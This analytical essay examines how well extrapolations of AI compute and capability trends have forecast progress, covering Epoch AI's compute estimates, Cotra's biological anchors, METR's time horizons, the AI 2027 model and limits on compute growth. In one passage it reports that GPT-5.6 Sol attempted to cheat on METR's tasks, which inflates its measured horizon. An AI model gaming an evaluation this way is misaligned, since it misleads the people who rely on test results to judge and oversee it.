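| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | – | 2×10^25 | 5×10^25 |

The first two rows are a retrodiction, a "forecast" of something already known. Epoch AI estimated the rate from data that included the models it wanted to predict, so a close match was likely. The next two rows are closer to a real backtest, and their forecasts are much less precise. For Gemini Ultra, the higher forecast is 15 times the lower one. Both outcomes lie between the two forecasts, and a forecaster who used the geometric mean of the rates, 4.7x, would have come close to both. However, there was no particular reason to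 choose that rate in 2020.

Even this version is easier than forecasting at the time would have been, because Epoch AI used a database that it had tripled in size since 2022 and a definition of "frontier" that it adopted in 2024. The best-known published trend in 2020 was OpenAI's, which overshot GPT-4's training compute by a factor of thousands.

Grok 4 is a better test because it came out in July 2025, more than a year after Epoch AI published its recommendation. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at 4x to 5x a year gives 5×10^26 to 8×10^26 FLOP for that date, and extrapolating from Gemini Ultra gives 4.5×10^26 to 6.5×10^26. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5×10^26 FLOP, which is close to what the lower end of the recommended range predicts.

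The result depends on the date of the check. In July 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run, while the forecast extrapolated from GPT-4 had risen to between 2×10^27 and 4×10^27 FLOP. By that comparison the forecast was four to eight times too high, though undisclosed training runs may explain more of the gap than slower growth does.

### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used compute trends for a much longer forecast. She estimated the compute needed to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI) by averaging several guesses based on biology, such as the computation in a human brain. She then projected the growth of effective compute to find when it would reach that amount. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

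Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data, using a 2025 review by John Crox of a related model by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year. Epoch AI's later figures give 10.7x, the product of 3.6x from more physical compute and 3.0x from better algorithms. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close, though they left out the growing length of training runs. About three-quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at 30% a year instead of 200% (3.0x).

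Cotra's main source was a study of six image-recognition models. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, which is equivalent to progress of about 1.7x a year. She reduced this rate because many groups could work directly on such a narrow benchmark, whereas progress towards a transformative system might be slower. Without that reduction, her forecast of effective compute would still have been far below Epoch AI's figure. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

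A threefold error in annual growth compounds quickly. Effective compute takes 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at 3.6x a year, but only 12 years at 10.7x. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model required roughly that much growth. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The new date is not yet a success for the method, because nobody knows whether 2030 is right. Astral Codex Ten observes that it matches current opinion, but this doesn't test the date, because current opinion relies on many of the same trends. The verdict on algorithmic progress is also insecure, because it treats Epoch AI's disputed estimate of 3.0x a year as an observation. If Whitfill's objection cut algorithmic progress to about 1.12x a year, effective compute would have grown 4.0x a year, and Cotra's 3.6x would have been nearly right.

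Her uncertainty is easier to criticise, because the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for important inputs, including the rate of algorithmic progress. Using a range for that rate would have widened the range of dates and shown how much the dates depended on it.

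### One year of METR's trend

METR's series allows a test over about a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes. METR's original paper, published the next month, gave a long-run doubling time of about seven months (207 days in this calculation) and a possible recent one of four months. Forecasters had both rates before any of the outcomes below.

| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast, 207-day doubling | Forecast, 4-month doubling | Measured |
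|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 min | 153 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 min | 284 min | 320 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 190 min | 430 min | 720 min |

Every outcome was above both forecasts. For Claude Opus 4.6, the forecast from the long-run rate was too low by a factor of 3.8, or 1.9 doublings, and the forecast from the four-month rate was too low by a factor of 1.7.

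The new task suite explains part of the first error. The long-run rate came from the old tasks, and Costa's link between the two suites implies that a 207-day doubling time on the old tasks corresponds to about 172 days on the new ones, which raises the forecast only from 190 to about 240 minutes. This is still too low even allowing for measurement error, since METR's lowest estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are about five hours.

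We can say much less about the four-month rate. Its forecast of just over seven hours lies inside METR's interval and above some of the alternative estimates, so we can't tell whether it was too high or too low. Ending the test with Claude Opus 4.6 also overstates the case for acceleration. According to Lee, that model's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader from only two months earlier. If the test had ended with GPT-5.2, at about six hours, the four-month forecast would have been only slightly too low.

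Results from the summer of 2026 don't settle which rate forecasts better. Extrapolating to July gives about 5 hours at the long-run rate and about 17 at the four-month rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is between the two forecasts, and 71 hours if the cheating attempts are excluded, which is far above both.

The extrapolation of the capability index passed a similar test by a wider margin. In late 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Converting that rate to ECI points and extending it from GPT-5's score of 150 gives 164 for September 2026, with a range of 161.5 to 167. GPT-6 Astra came out that month and scored 166, about two months of progress above the central estimate. The range covers only uncertainty in the slope, but this is still one of the cleaner tests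 available because the forecasters published the rate before the outcome was known.

### Forecasts that people made from these trends

People rarely extend a trend line mechanically. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast of the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came a few weeks later, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

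She may have given up on it too soon, since Todd's indirect estimate of 30 to 40 hours for November 2026 falls within her range. Her 60% interval is 1.4 doublings wide. If METR's record at the end of the year were 35 hours, her interval score would also be 1.4. If the record were 71 hours, the score would be 5.6. How METR treats cheating could therefore affect her score more than anything she did.

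A larger set of forecasts will also be difficult to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). One question was about METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026. Reasonable changes to METR's analysis can double a recent model's 80% horizon, so the forecasts' scores may depend on which version of the analysis is used.

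Expertise in a subject may not help much with such questions. In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

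Some forecasts based on METR's chart predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed that growth in time horizons would accelerate. That August, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, compared the scenario with GPT-5. The accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026. One commenter also noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, by the end of August. The best score had risen from about 64% to 75%, roughly half the expected gain.

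The AI Futures Project later graded its own scenario. It first estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, then revised this to about 75%. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen after 3.1 years at the 65% pace and after 2.7 years at the 75% pace. This conversion assumes that the relative pace stays constant, which is doubtful because the scenario's main feature is acceleration.

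By another measure, progress in late 2026 was ahead of the scenario. METR found that capability growth at Anthropic had nearly doubled, and the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Cotra (2026) likewise argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the finding implies much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected.

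Outsiders cannot repeat this test. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI's figures show a much smaller deviation from the old trend. Its internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

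The same report has data on real research work, the area where Naam thinks METR's chart overstates progress. Between March and the autumn of 2026, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two percentages at each time gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in the autumn, growth of about 2.6x in roughly seven months. A seven-month doubling time would give 2x over that period, and a four-month one 3.4x.

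On the same curves, however, the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. That fits Naam's complaint, which concerns 80% success. The calculation is rough, because each curve is drawn from only two percentages and the 80% figures lie far below the two-hour range. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Still, the growth rate on real work was close to what METR's trends imply at one success rate and far below it at another, so a backtest must specify the success rate in advance.

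### Size and direction of the errors

Converting the errors into yearly factors makes forecasts of different lengths easier to compare.

| Forecast | Length | Total error | Error per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute trend, AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 | 5.4 years | 8,500x too high | 5.3x |
| Cotra's effective compute, against Epoch AI's later rates | 5 years | 230x too low | 3.0x |
| METR's 207-day doubling, to Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 months | 3.8x too low | 4.1x |
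| METR's 4-month doubling, to Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 months | 1.7x too low | 1.7x |
| Epoch AI's 4x to 5x a year, GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 2.3 years | Up to 1.7x too high | Up to 1.25x |

Extrapolations of long-run capability trends have mostly underestimated progress since 2024, while the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* overestimated it for 2025. Straight lines at a recent growth rate were the most accurate in the tests of METR's time horizons, the ECI and Grok 4. But OpenAI's 2018 trend was also a straight line at a recent rate, and it had the largest error because its growth rate was wrong.

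Individual forecasters have erred in both directions too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls taking seriously the possibility of an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was little more than two hours. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up by 1.9x overall, mostly because of AI.

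There are far fewer independent cases than forecasts. GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Grok 4 are all tests of the same compute trend in the same database. The three METR outcomes share a set of tasks and a starting model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If that model's true horizon was 70 minutes, all six forecasts started about 15% too low. Cotra, the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel all predicted the same METR measure.

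A record this small cannot show whether forecasters' intervals are wide enough. A forecaster whose 90% intervals really contain only 70% of outcomes would still have all three outcomes fall inside them in about a third of sets of three independent tests. With 20 independent tests, the overconfidence would be easier to see, because this forecaster would miss six on average and a well-calibrated one would miss two. METR's series starts in 2019, so it allows at most two non-overlapping tests of a three-year forecast, and the earlier forecast would be fitted to only a few models.

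## Judging whether the causes of a trend will continue

A handful of backtests cannot show how long a trend will last, so forecasters also argue from its causes. Those who expect a trend to persist usually point out that it has already held through several changes of method. They argue that its causes will either continue or be replaced by others, so the trend should hold through the forecast period.

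The claim about the past is mostly true of AI capabilities. Time horizons kept growing as developers shifted from scaling up pre-training to training models to reason, but growth on both METR's chart and the ECI sped up around that time. The claim about replacements is harder to check because it concerns methods that nobody has invented yet.

### How successive S-curves form a straight line

Moore's law is the standard example of a trend that continued because new techniques replaced old ones. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. It did, and then doubled about every two years for decades. No single technique lasted that long. Smaller transistors let engineers raise clock speeds from about 5 MHz in 1981 to 2 GHz in 2000, but heat stopped the rise near 3.5 GHz. Chipmakers then used the extra transistors to put several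 processors on each chip.

In an invented example, every new training method eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten. Each method's gain follows an S-curve on a logarithmic scale and takes 2.2 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its total. If a new method reaches its halfway point every two years, the horizon doubles about every seven months, as in METR's long-run trend. The doubling time varies only between 6.3 and 8.4 months, so the growth rate would look constant on a noisy chart.

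Suppose no method follows the latest one. A forecaster who watched only the chart would get very little warning of the slowdown. Growth is only 6% below normal when the latest method is halfway through its gain, but 50% below a year later and 94% below a year after that.

Defenders of simple extrapolation reply that demand for progress outlasts any one method. As a method slows, they argue, money and researchers move to alternatives, and the obstacles ahead are easier to list than the inventions that will overcome them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) collects predictions of a plateau that failed for this or other reasons. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, energy forecasters repeatedly expected solar installations to level off, and newer models soon exceeded the plateau that Ge and colleagues had fitted to METR's data.

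The essay also describes a succession that ended. Airspeed records rose through three or four generations of engines, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic or regulatory support to develop the next one.

### Lindy's law and selected examples

For a trend whose causes are unknown, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law, which says that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version the essay uses, a trend that is *T* years old ends within the next *t* years with probability

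*t* / (*T* + *t*)

The AI trend is seven years old, counting from 2019. Its median remaining life is then seven years, and it has a 22% chance of ending within two.

Under Lindy's law, the chance that a trend will end soon depends on when it began. Training compute has grown quickly since about 2010, which would give an 11% chance of an end within two years. The faster growth that came with reasoning models began in September 2024, which would give a 50% chance. Lindy's law doesn't specify which start date to use.

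Lindy's law also assumes that the forecaster came across the trend at a random point in its life, whereas people tend to discuss trends because they have lasted. Suppose that 1,000 technologies each have a 10% chance of leaving their trend every year. After 50 years, about five would still be on trend, and people would call those trends laws. Lindy's law would predict a 2% chance of each ending in the next year, but the true chance would still be 10%.

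Moore's law is open to the same objection. In 2000 both component counts and clock speeds had risen exponentially for decades, but only component counts continued to do so. A list of failed plateau predictions is also selective, because it leaves out the plateaus that people predicted correctly. Even in the essay, Lindy's law is a fallback for when the causes of a trend are unknown, and a good deal is known about what drives compute growth.

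### Splitting up the growth of training compute

A model's training compute is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to each factor for frontier models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
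| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

The three rates multiply to only 3.6x because different models are missing different figures. Among models with all three figures, the product grew by 4.3x a year. On a log scale, more chips contributed about 40% of the growth and longer runs about a third. Developers also used their chips slightly more efficiently each year, but Epoch AI had data on this for only 22 models and left this factor out.

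Training time clearly cannot keep growing at this rate. A three-month run that lengthened 1.53-fold every year would take more than 17 years after a decade. Long before that, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit that Epoch AI expects around May 2027. To derive the limit, suppose a model must be ready by a fixed date and the developer has to use the chips and algorithms available when the run starts. Waiting improves the technology but leaves less time to train. If technology improves at a continuous rate *g*, the best length for the run is 1/*g*. With Epoch AI's estimates of 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for chip performance per dollar, that is

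1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The result depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. The limit would be 12 months at 2x a year and less than six months at 6x.

If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2x to about 2.7x a year. Over five years, compute would then grow 150-fold instead of 1,260-fold. Developers could prevent the slowdown by increasing the number of chips per run 2.6-fold every year instead of 1.7-fold, either by building faster or by spreading a run over several sites. A forecaster who extends the old trend line past 2027 assumes that developers will add chips at this faster rate.

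### Where the additional chips come from

AI developers have so far got more chips partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute kept growing 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

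The newest data imply an earlier limit. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of new chips had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate, two companies whose compute grew 4x a year would go from holding 20% of the stock to holding all of it in under three and a half years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry's output.

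That output grows with capital spending and with the chip performance each dollar buys. The largest cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches the observed annual growth of new capacity. If the share did not rise, growth of 4x a year would require spending to grow 2.7x a year. Spending would then go from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of current annual world GDP.

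Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, extrapolated the growth of capital invested in individual companies, which was 2.2x a year at OpenAI, 3.5x at Anthropic and 3.3x at xAI. At those rates, the three would have received about $23 trillion by July 2030, compared with $14.3 trillion in all sovereign wealth funds. By July 2033 the total would be over $860 trillion, more than the world's wealth of about $500 trillion. Growth must slow before then unless AI itself creates most of the money.

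Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates how fast compute will grow when spending stops growing. The computing power of the largest training systems was rising 3.55x a year and their cost 2.35x. At that rate, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure unaffordable unless AI has transformed the economy by then. With flat budgets, compute would grow only as chips improve, by 1.4x a year. It would then take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028.

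One commenter thought this too pessimistic and proposed 1.56x a year, because chip production would keep expanding even if investment grew more slowly. Both rates are far below the current one. Nesov also expects developers to run short of text. An efficient model trained on the 2028 system could need 1,400 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), while an unfiltered archive of the web holds about 240 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but the benefit shrinks beyond that.

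### Longer lead times

Growth could slow before funding runs out. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that larger investments take longer to produce a working model, and that investors will want to see returns at one scale before they pay for the next.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
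| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times grow by about a year with every tenfold rise in scale. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, and the amount was growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects lengthening lead times to delay this until around 2035. The delay is much more than one year per tenfold increase because the added waits accumulate from one round of investment to the next.

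The size of the effect is a rough guess. The same essay also puts it at eight months per tenfold increase and calls four months plausible. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual year or two. Investors may also be willing to judge returns from revenue or benchmarks before a new site opens, which would remove much of the wait.

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That was roughly triple its 2025 budget and well above the 2.2x growth in the essay's baseline forecast. But the companies were still renting capacity that others had built or planned earlier, so this growth is weak evidence of how fast compute will grow once they depend on new chip factories. The argument also concerns a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger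 share.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will probably continue until 2030. It identifies changes in investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown, and the automation of research as a possible cause of acceleration.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

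A forecaster of capabilities also has to know how strongly they depend on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon *Y* depends only on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of algorithms *A*, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute *E*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

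Here λ describes how much faster algorithms improve with more experimental compute, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. When *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithms settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in training compute. If ε is constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon, because fewer experiments slow the algorithms too.

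OpenAI's compute and the horizons of its models both rose exponentially from about 2019 to 2025, at nearly the same rate. To avoid collinearity, Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, estimating most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between size and data.

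This supports a constant ε over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the evidence comes from two model families, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. Ho, Denain and colleagues also found the returns to compute suspiciously low for one of the two families, Llama 3.1.

OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030 imply that compute will grow at roughly the past rate until about 2028 and much more slowly afterwards. Under that forecast, the 50% horizon reaches one working month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than on the simple trend.

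The delay is longer at 80% success because 80% horizons are shorter than 50% horizons, so they have further to go when the slowdown starts. If growth falls to a third of its old rate, each remaining year of progress on the old trend takes three years. A threshold that was one year away on the old trend when growth slowed is reached two years late, and one that was three years away is reached six years late. When Whitfill and colleagues also included the levelling-off among the largest models, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success rose from two years to seven.

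The forecast excludes a takeoff driven by software alone, because research labour has no effect on algorithms in the main model. In a variant that includes human researchers, halving compute growth still lowers horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model, if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year. AI could reduce this effect by adding to the research workforce. With the variant's figures, the effective workforce would have to grow about 5.5x a year to cancel out a halving of compute growth.

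Recent data also fit the model poorly. A four-month doubling time means that horizons grow 8x a year. Under the model, compute should have grown about as fast, but OpenAI's total computing power grew only about 4x a year. Something besides the quantity of compute, probably the new reasoning methods, seems to have contributed. That makes the seven-year delay less certain, but it doesn't show that horizons would keep growing if compute growth slowed, because it has not yet slowed.

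### Reasons to expect faster or slower growth

Spending plans in 2026 suggest that growth will continue for at least a year or two. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will reach $770 billion in 2026 and exceed $1 trillion in 2027. Its February projection for the first quarter was within 1% of the actual figure, though one quarter is a short test. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

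Revenue has so far grown quickly enough to attract the money. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x, so the growth rate of the total rises even if neither company accelerates.

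The companies' forecasts of slower growth have a poor record. In 2025 Anthropic's base case for its 2027 revenue was $12 billion, with a high case of $34.5 billion. By May 2026 its revenue was approaching an annual rate of $45 billion. This matters for Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, because the slowdown in it comes from a projection that OpenAI made in 2025.

AI's growing role in AI research could also raise the rate of progress from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. At that pace, spending would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend cannot last long. Spending on agents is also an input to research, and it may grow much faster than the results.

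Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, expects appreciable slowing from 2027. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a model's remaining prediction error takes about a million times as much compute. A million-fold increase takes 8.6 years if compute grows 5x a year, 14 years at 2.7x and 41 years at 1.4x. Ord also expects the boost from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning to fade once it takes up a large share of training compute.

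Time horizons have grown exponentially while prediction error fell slowly, so slow progress on prediction error need not mean slow progress on useful tasks. Even if spending stayed flat, algorithmic progress of 3x a year and chip improvements of 1.4x a year would still raise effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. But this assumes that algorithms would improve as fast without growing compute for experiments. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many innovations help mainly at larger scale, algorithms would improve more slowly.

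### Observations that would favour each side

Some signs should appear in the compute data before they appear in capabilities.

| Quantity | Latest figure | Would favour persistence | Would favour slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5x a year | 2.5x or more through 2028 | A fall towards 1.5x, the rate from better chips alone |
| Capital spending of cloud companies | $770 billion projected for 2026 | Well over $1 trillion in 2027 | Cuts to the 2027 plans |
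| Time to build a gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years | The same time for larger sites | About a year more at ten times the scale |
| Largest data centre | Record doubles every 7 months | New sites keep to that pace | Longer gaps between records |

The last row already shows a possible slowdown. The largest known site in November 2026 had the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the record will have taken at least 11 months per doubling over that period.

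Comparing compute with capability would be more informative than tracking either alone. If capabilities kept growing at the old rate for several years after compute slowed, better methods would have replaced compute as the driver. If both slowed by similar proportions, that would support Whitfill and colleagues. If capabilities slowed while compute kept growing, Ord's view of diminishing returns would be more plausible. As long as both keep growing, the data are consistent with all three explanations.

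If compute growth slowed, capabilities would probably take time to show it, because developers would still be learning to use the hardware they had just bought. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Steady capability growth in the first two years after such a slowdown would therefore be weak evidence that the trend no longer depends on compute.

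## Dating the automation of AI research with an accelerating curve

If the causes of the time-horizon trend persist, a forecaster can extend it to the level at which AI could take over coding at an AI company. Coding is only part of AI research, but it is the part that METR's tasks measure best. If the doubling time stays constant, the date depends on that doubling time, the current horizon and the required horizon. The AI Futures Project, which has published the most detailed forecasts of this kind, adds a factor *d* that makes each doubling take longer or shorter than the last. There is little data on *d*, and changing it can move the date by many years.

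### How the factor *d* works

If the first doubling takes *D* months, the second takes *dD*, the third *d*²*D*, and so on. Together, *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 + *d* + *d*² + … + *d*^(*n*−1)) = *D* × (1 − *d*^*n*) / (1 − *d*)

When *d* is below 1, *d*^*n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time, *D*/(1 − *d*). With *D* at 4 months, that time is 40 months if *d* is 0.9 and about 27 months if it is 0.85. When *d* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, *n* doublings take *nD* months, and the horizon never becomes infinite.

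The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours and a first doubling time of 4 months. A horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) is 7.4 doublings away.

| Horizon reached | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.92 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 15 months | 14 months | 13 months | 12 months |
| 1 working year | 30 months | 23 months | 22 months | 19 months |
| 10 working years | 43 months | 30 months | 27 months | 22 months |
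| 125 working years | 57 months | 35 months | 31 months | 24 months |
| Infinite | Never | 50 months | 40 months | 27 months |

The choice of *d* hardly affects the date of a one-month horizon, which is one reason current data cannot settle its value. But it does affect how much the required horizon matters. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 years delays the predicted date by 28 months if *d* is 1, but by only about 10 months if *d* is 0.9.

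These dates assume steady growth in effective compute. The AI Futures Project applies *d* to the orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute that each doubling needs, and calculates the calendar time separately. Later doublings take longer than in the table if developers run short of chips, and less time if AI speeds up research. The horizon's doubling time can therefore shrink even when *d* is 1.

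### The *AI 2027* forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents the model behind the *AI 2027* scenario and uses it to estimate when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that a company could run, with 5% of its computing budget, in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, with each copy doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

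They used the same estimates for most inputs, but disagreed about the required horizon and, slightly, about the probability that doublings would get faster. The ranges in brackets are 80% intervals.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon, at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| First doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Required horizon | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
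| Probability that doublings get faster (*d* = 0.9) | 45% | 40% |
| Probability that doublings stay the same (*d* = 1) | 45% | 50% |
| Probability that doublings get slower (*d* = 1.1) | 10% | 10% |

With Lifland's central values, the horizon reaches 10 years after 73 months if *d* is 1 and after 37 months if *d* is 0.9. With Jurkovic's lower requirement, the corresponding times are 45 and 29 months. The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI systems internally than they have released.

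The last adjustment is for AI's own contribution to research. In Lifland's version, AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.1, and a superhuman coder would speed it up 8.5-fold. The model raised the multiplier gradually from the first value to the second, which shortened all the waits. His median date was August 2027, 28 months after publication. Without this speedup, even his accelerating curve takes about 40 months, so the early median depended heavily on the speedup.

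Lifland and Jurkovic built a second model, which starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench and adds time for each difference between those research tasks and real work. For example, Lifland's central estimates were three months for handling larger codebases and six months for working without ready-made tests and detailed instructions. His median from this model was 2028. After considering factors outside both models, Lifland put his median at 2030 and Jurkovic put his at 2028.

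### How long a horizon automation requires

Lifland first estimated that a superhuman coder would need a six-month horizon on real work, with task lengths based on how long the best people take when they have strong incentives. He then converted this to METR's scale, which uses different tasks and testers with less expertise, to get his 10-year requirement. The conversion adds more than four doublings.

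His 80% interval for the requirement runs from one month to 1,200 years, which is about 14 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the forecast date varies by 62 months across that interval. With *d* at 0.9, it varies by only 13 months, because the curve is nearly vertical by the time it reaches the longer horizons. An accelerating curve therefore makes the forecast look more precise, even though nobody knows the requirement well.

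The meaning of the longest horizons is also unclear. METR bases task lengths on successful attempts, which works when most skilled people would eventually succeed. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, but many capable mathematicians had failed, so calling the proof a seven-year task for a mathematician would be misleading. An AI that completed half of such "seven-year tasks" might be far better than any human expert.

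### The argument for an infinite horizon

The main argument for a *d* below 1 comes from METR's original paper, and the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* develops it. Suppose developers eventually build an AI that can do every task that people can, whatever its length, with at least 80% success. Its 80% horizon is then infinite, because its success rate doesn't fall below 80% at any task length. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI needs only a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

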